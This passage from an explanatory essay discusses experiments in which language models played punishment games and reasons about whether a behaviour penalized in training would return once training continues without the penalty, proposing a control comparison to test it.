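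If punishment ended in that group and Llama kept contributing, this would not count as persistence after punishment, because the model had contributed generously with very little punishment to learn from. It may have contributed because of its training, the rewards or the mere possibility of punishment. Some models built for step-by-step reasoning contributed much less, with o1-mini averaging only 5.4 tokens. The researchers ran these games in early 2025, so the figures may not hold for current models.

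A control group that never faced sanctions, like Cahyono's pairs that never received a reward, would show how much of the obedience came from the sanctions.

### If training resumes

None of these experiments with language models changed the models' weights, so they can't show whether a behaviour that developers penalized in training returns when training continues without the penalty. The mechanisms in simpler learners suggest that this depends on the kind of training.

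If the model learns from its own responses, it has the same problem SpireZero had with its abandoned card. If the penalty has made a certain answer so rare that the model gives it once in a million responses, a further 100,000 training samples have only about a 10 per cent chance of including it. In most runs, the model would get no direct evidence that the penalty has gone.

Training on written examples removes that obstacle. If the examples contain the penalized answer, the model learns from it even if it would not have produced that answer itself, just as the orchard agent learns from fruit that an experimenter makes it take. The behaviour could therefore return quickly.

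A penalized behaviour could also return without the agent getting any evidence about the penalty. The same weights serve many behaviours, so training on one task can weaken or restore what the model learned on another, as happened to the agent that kept forgetting and relearning how to cross a grid. To test whether ending the penalty caused the return, a developer would need to train a second copy of the model on the same new tasks with the old penalty still in force. If the behaviour returned in both copies, the end of the penalty would not be the reason.
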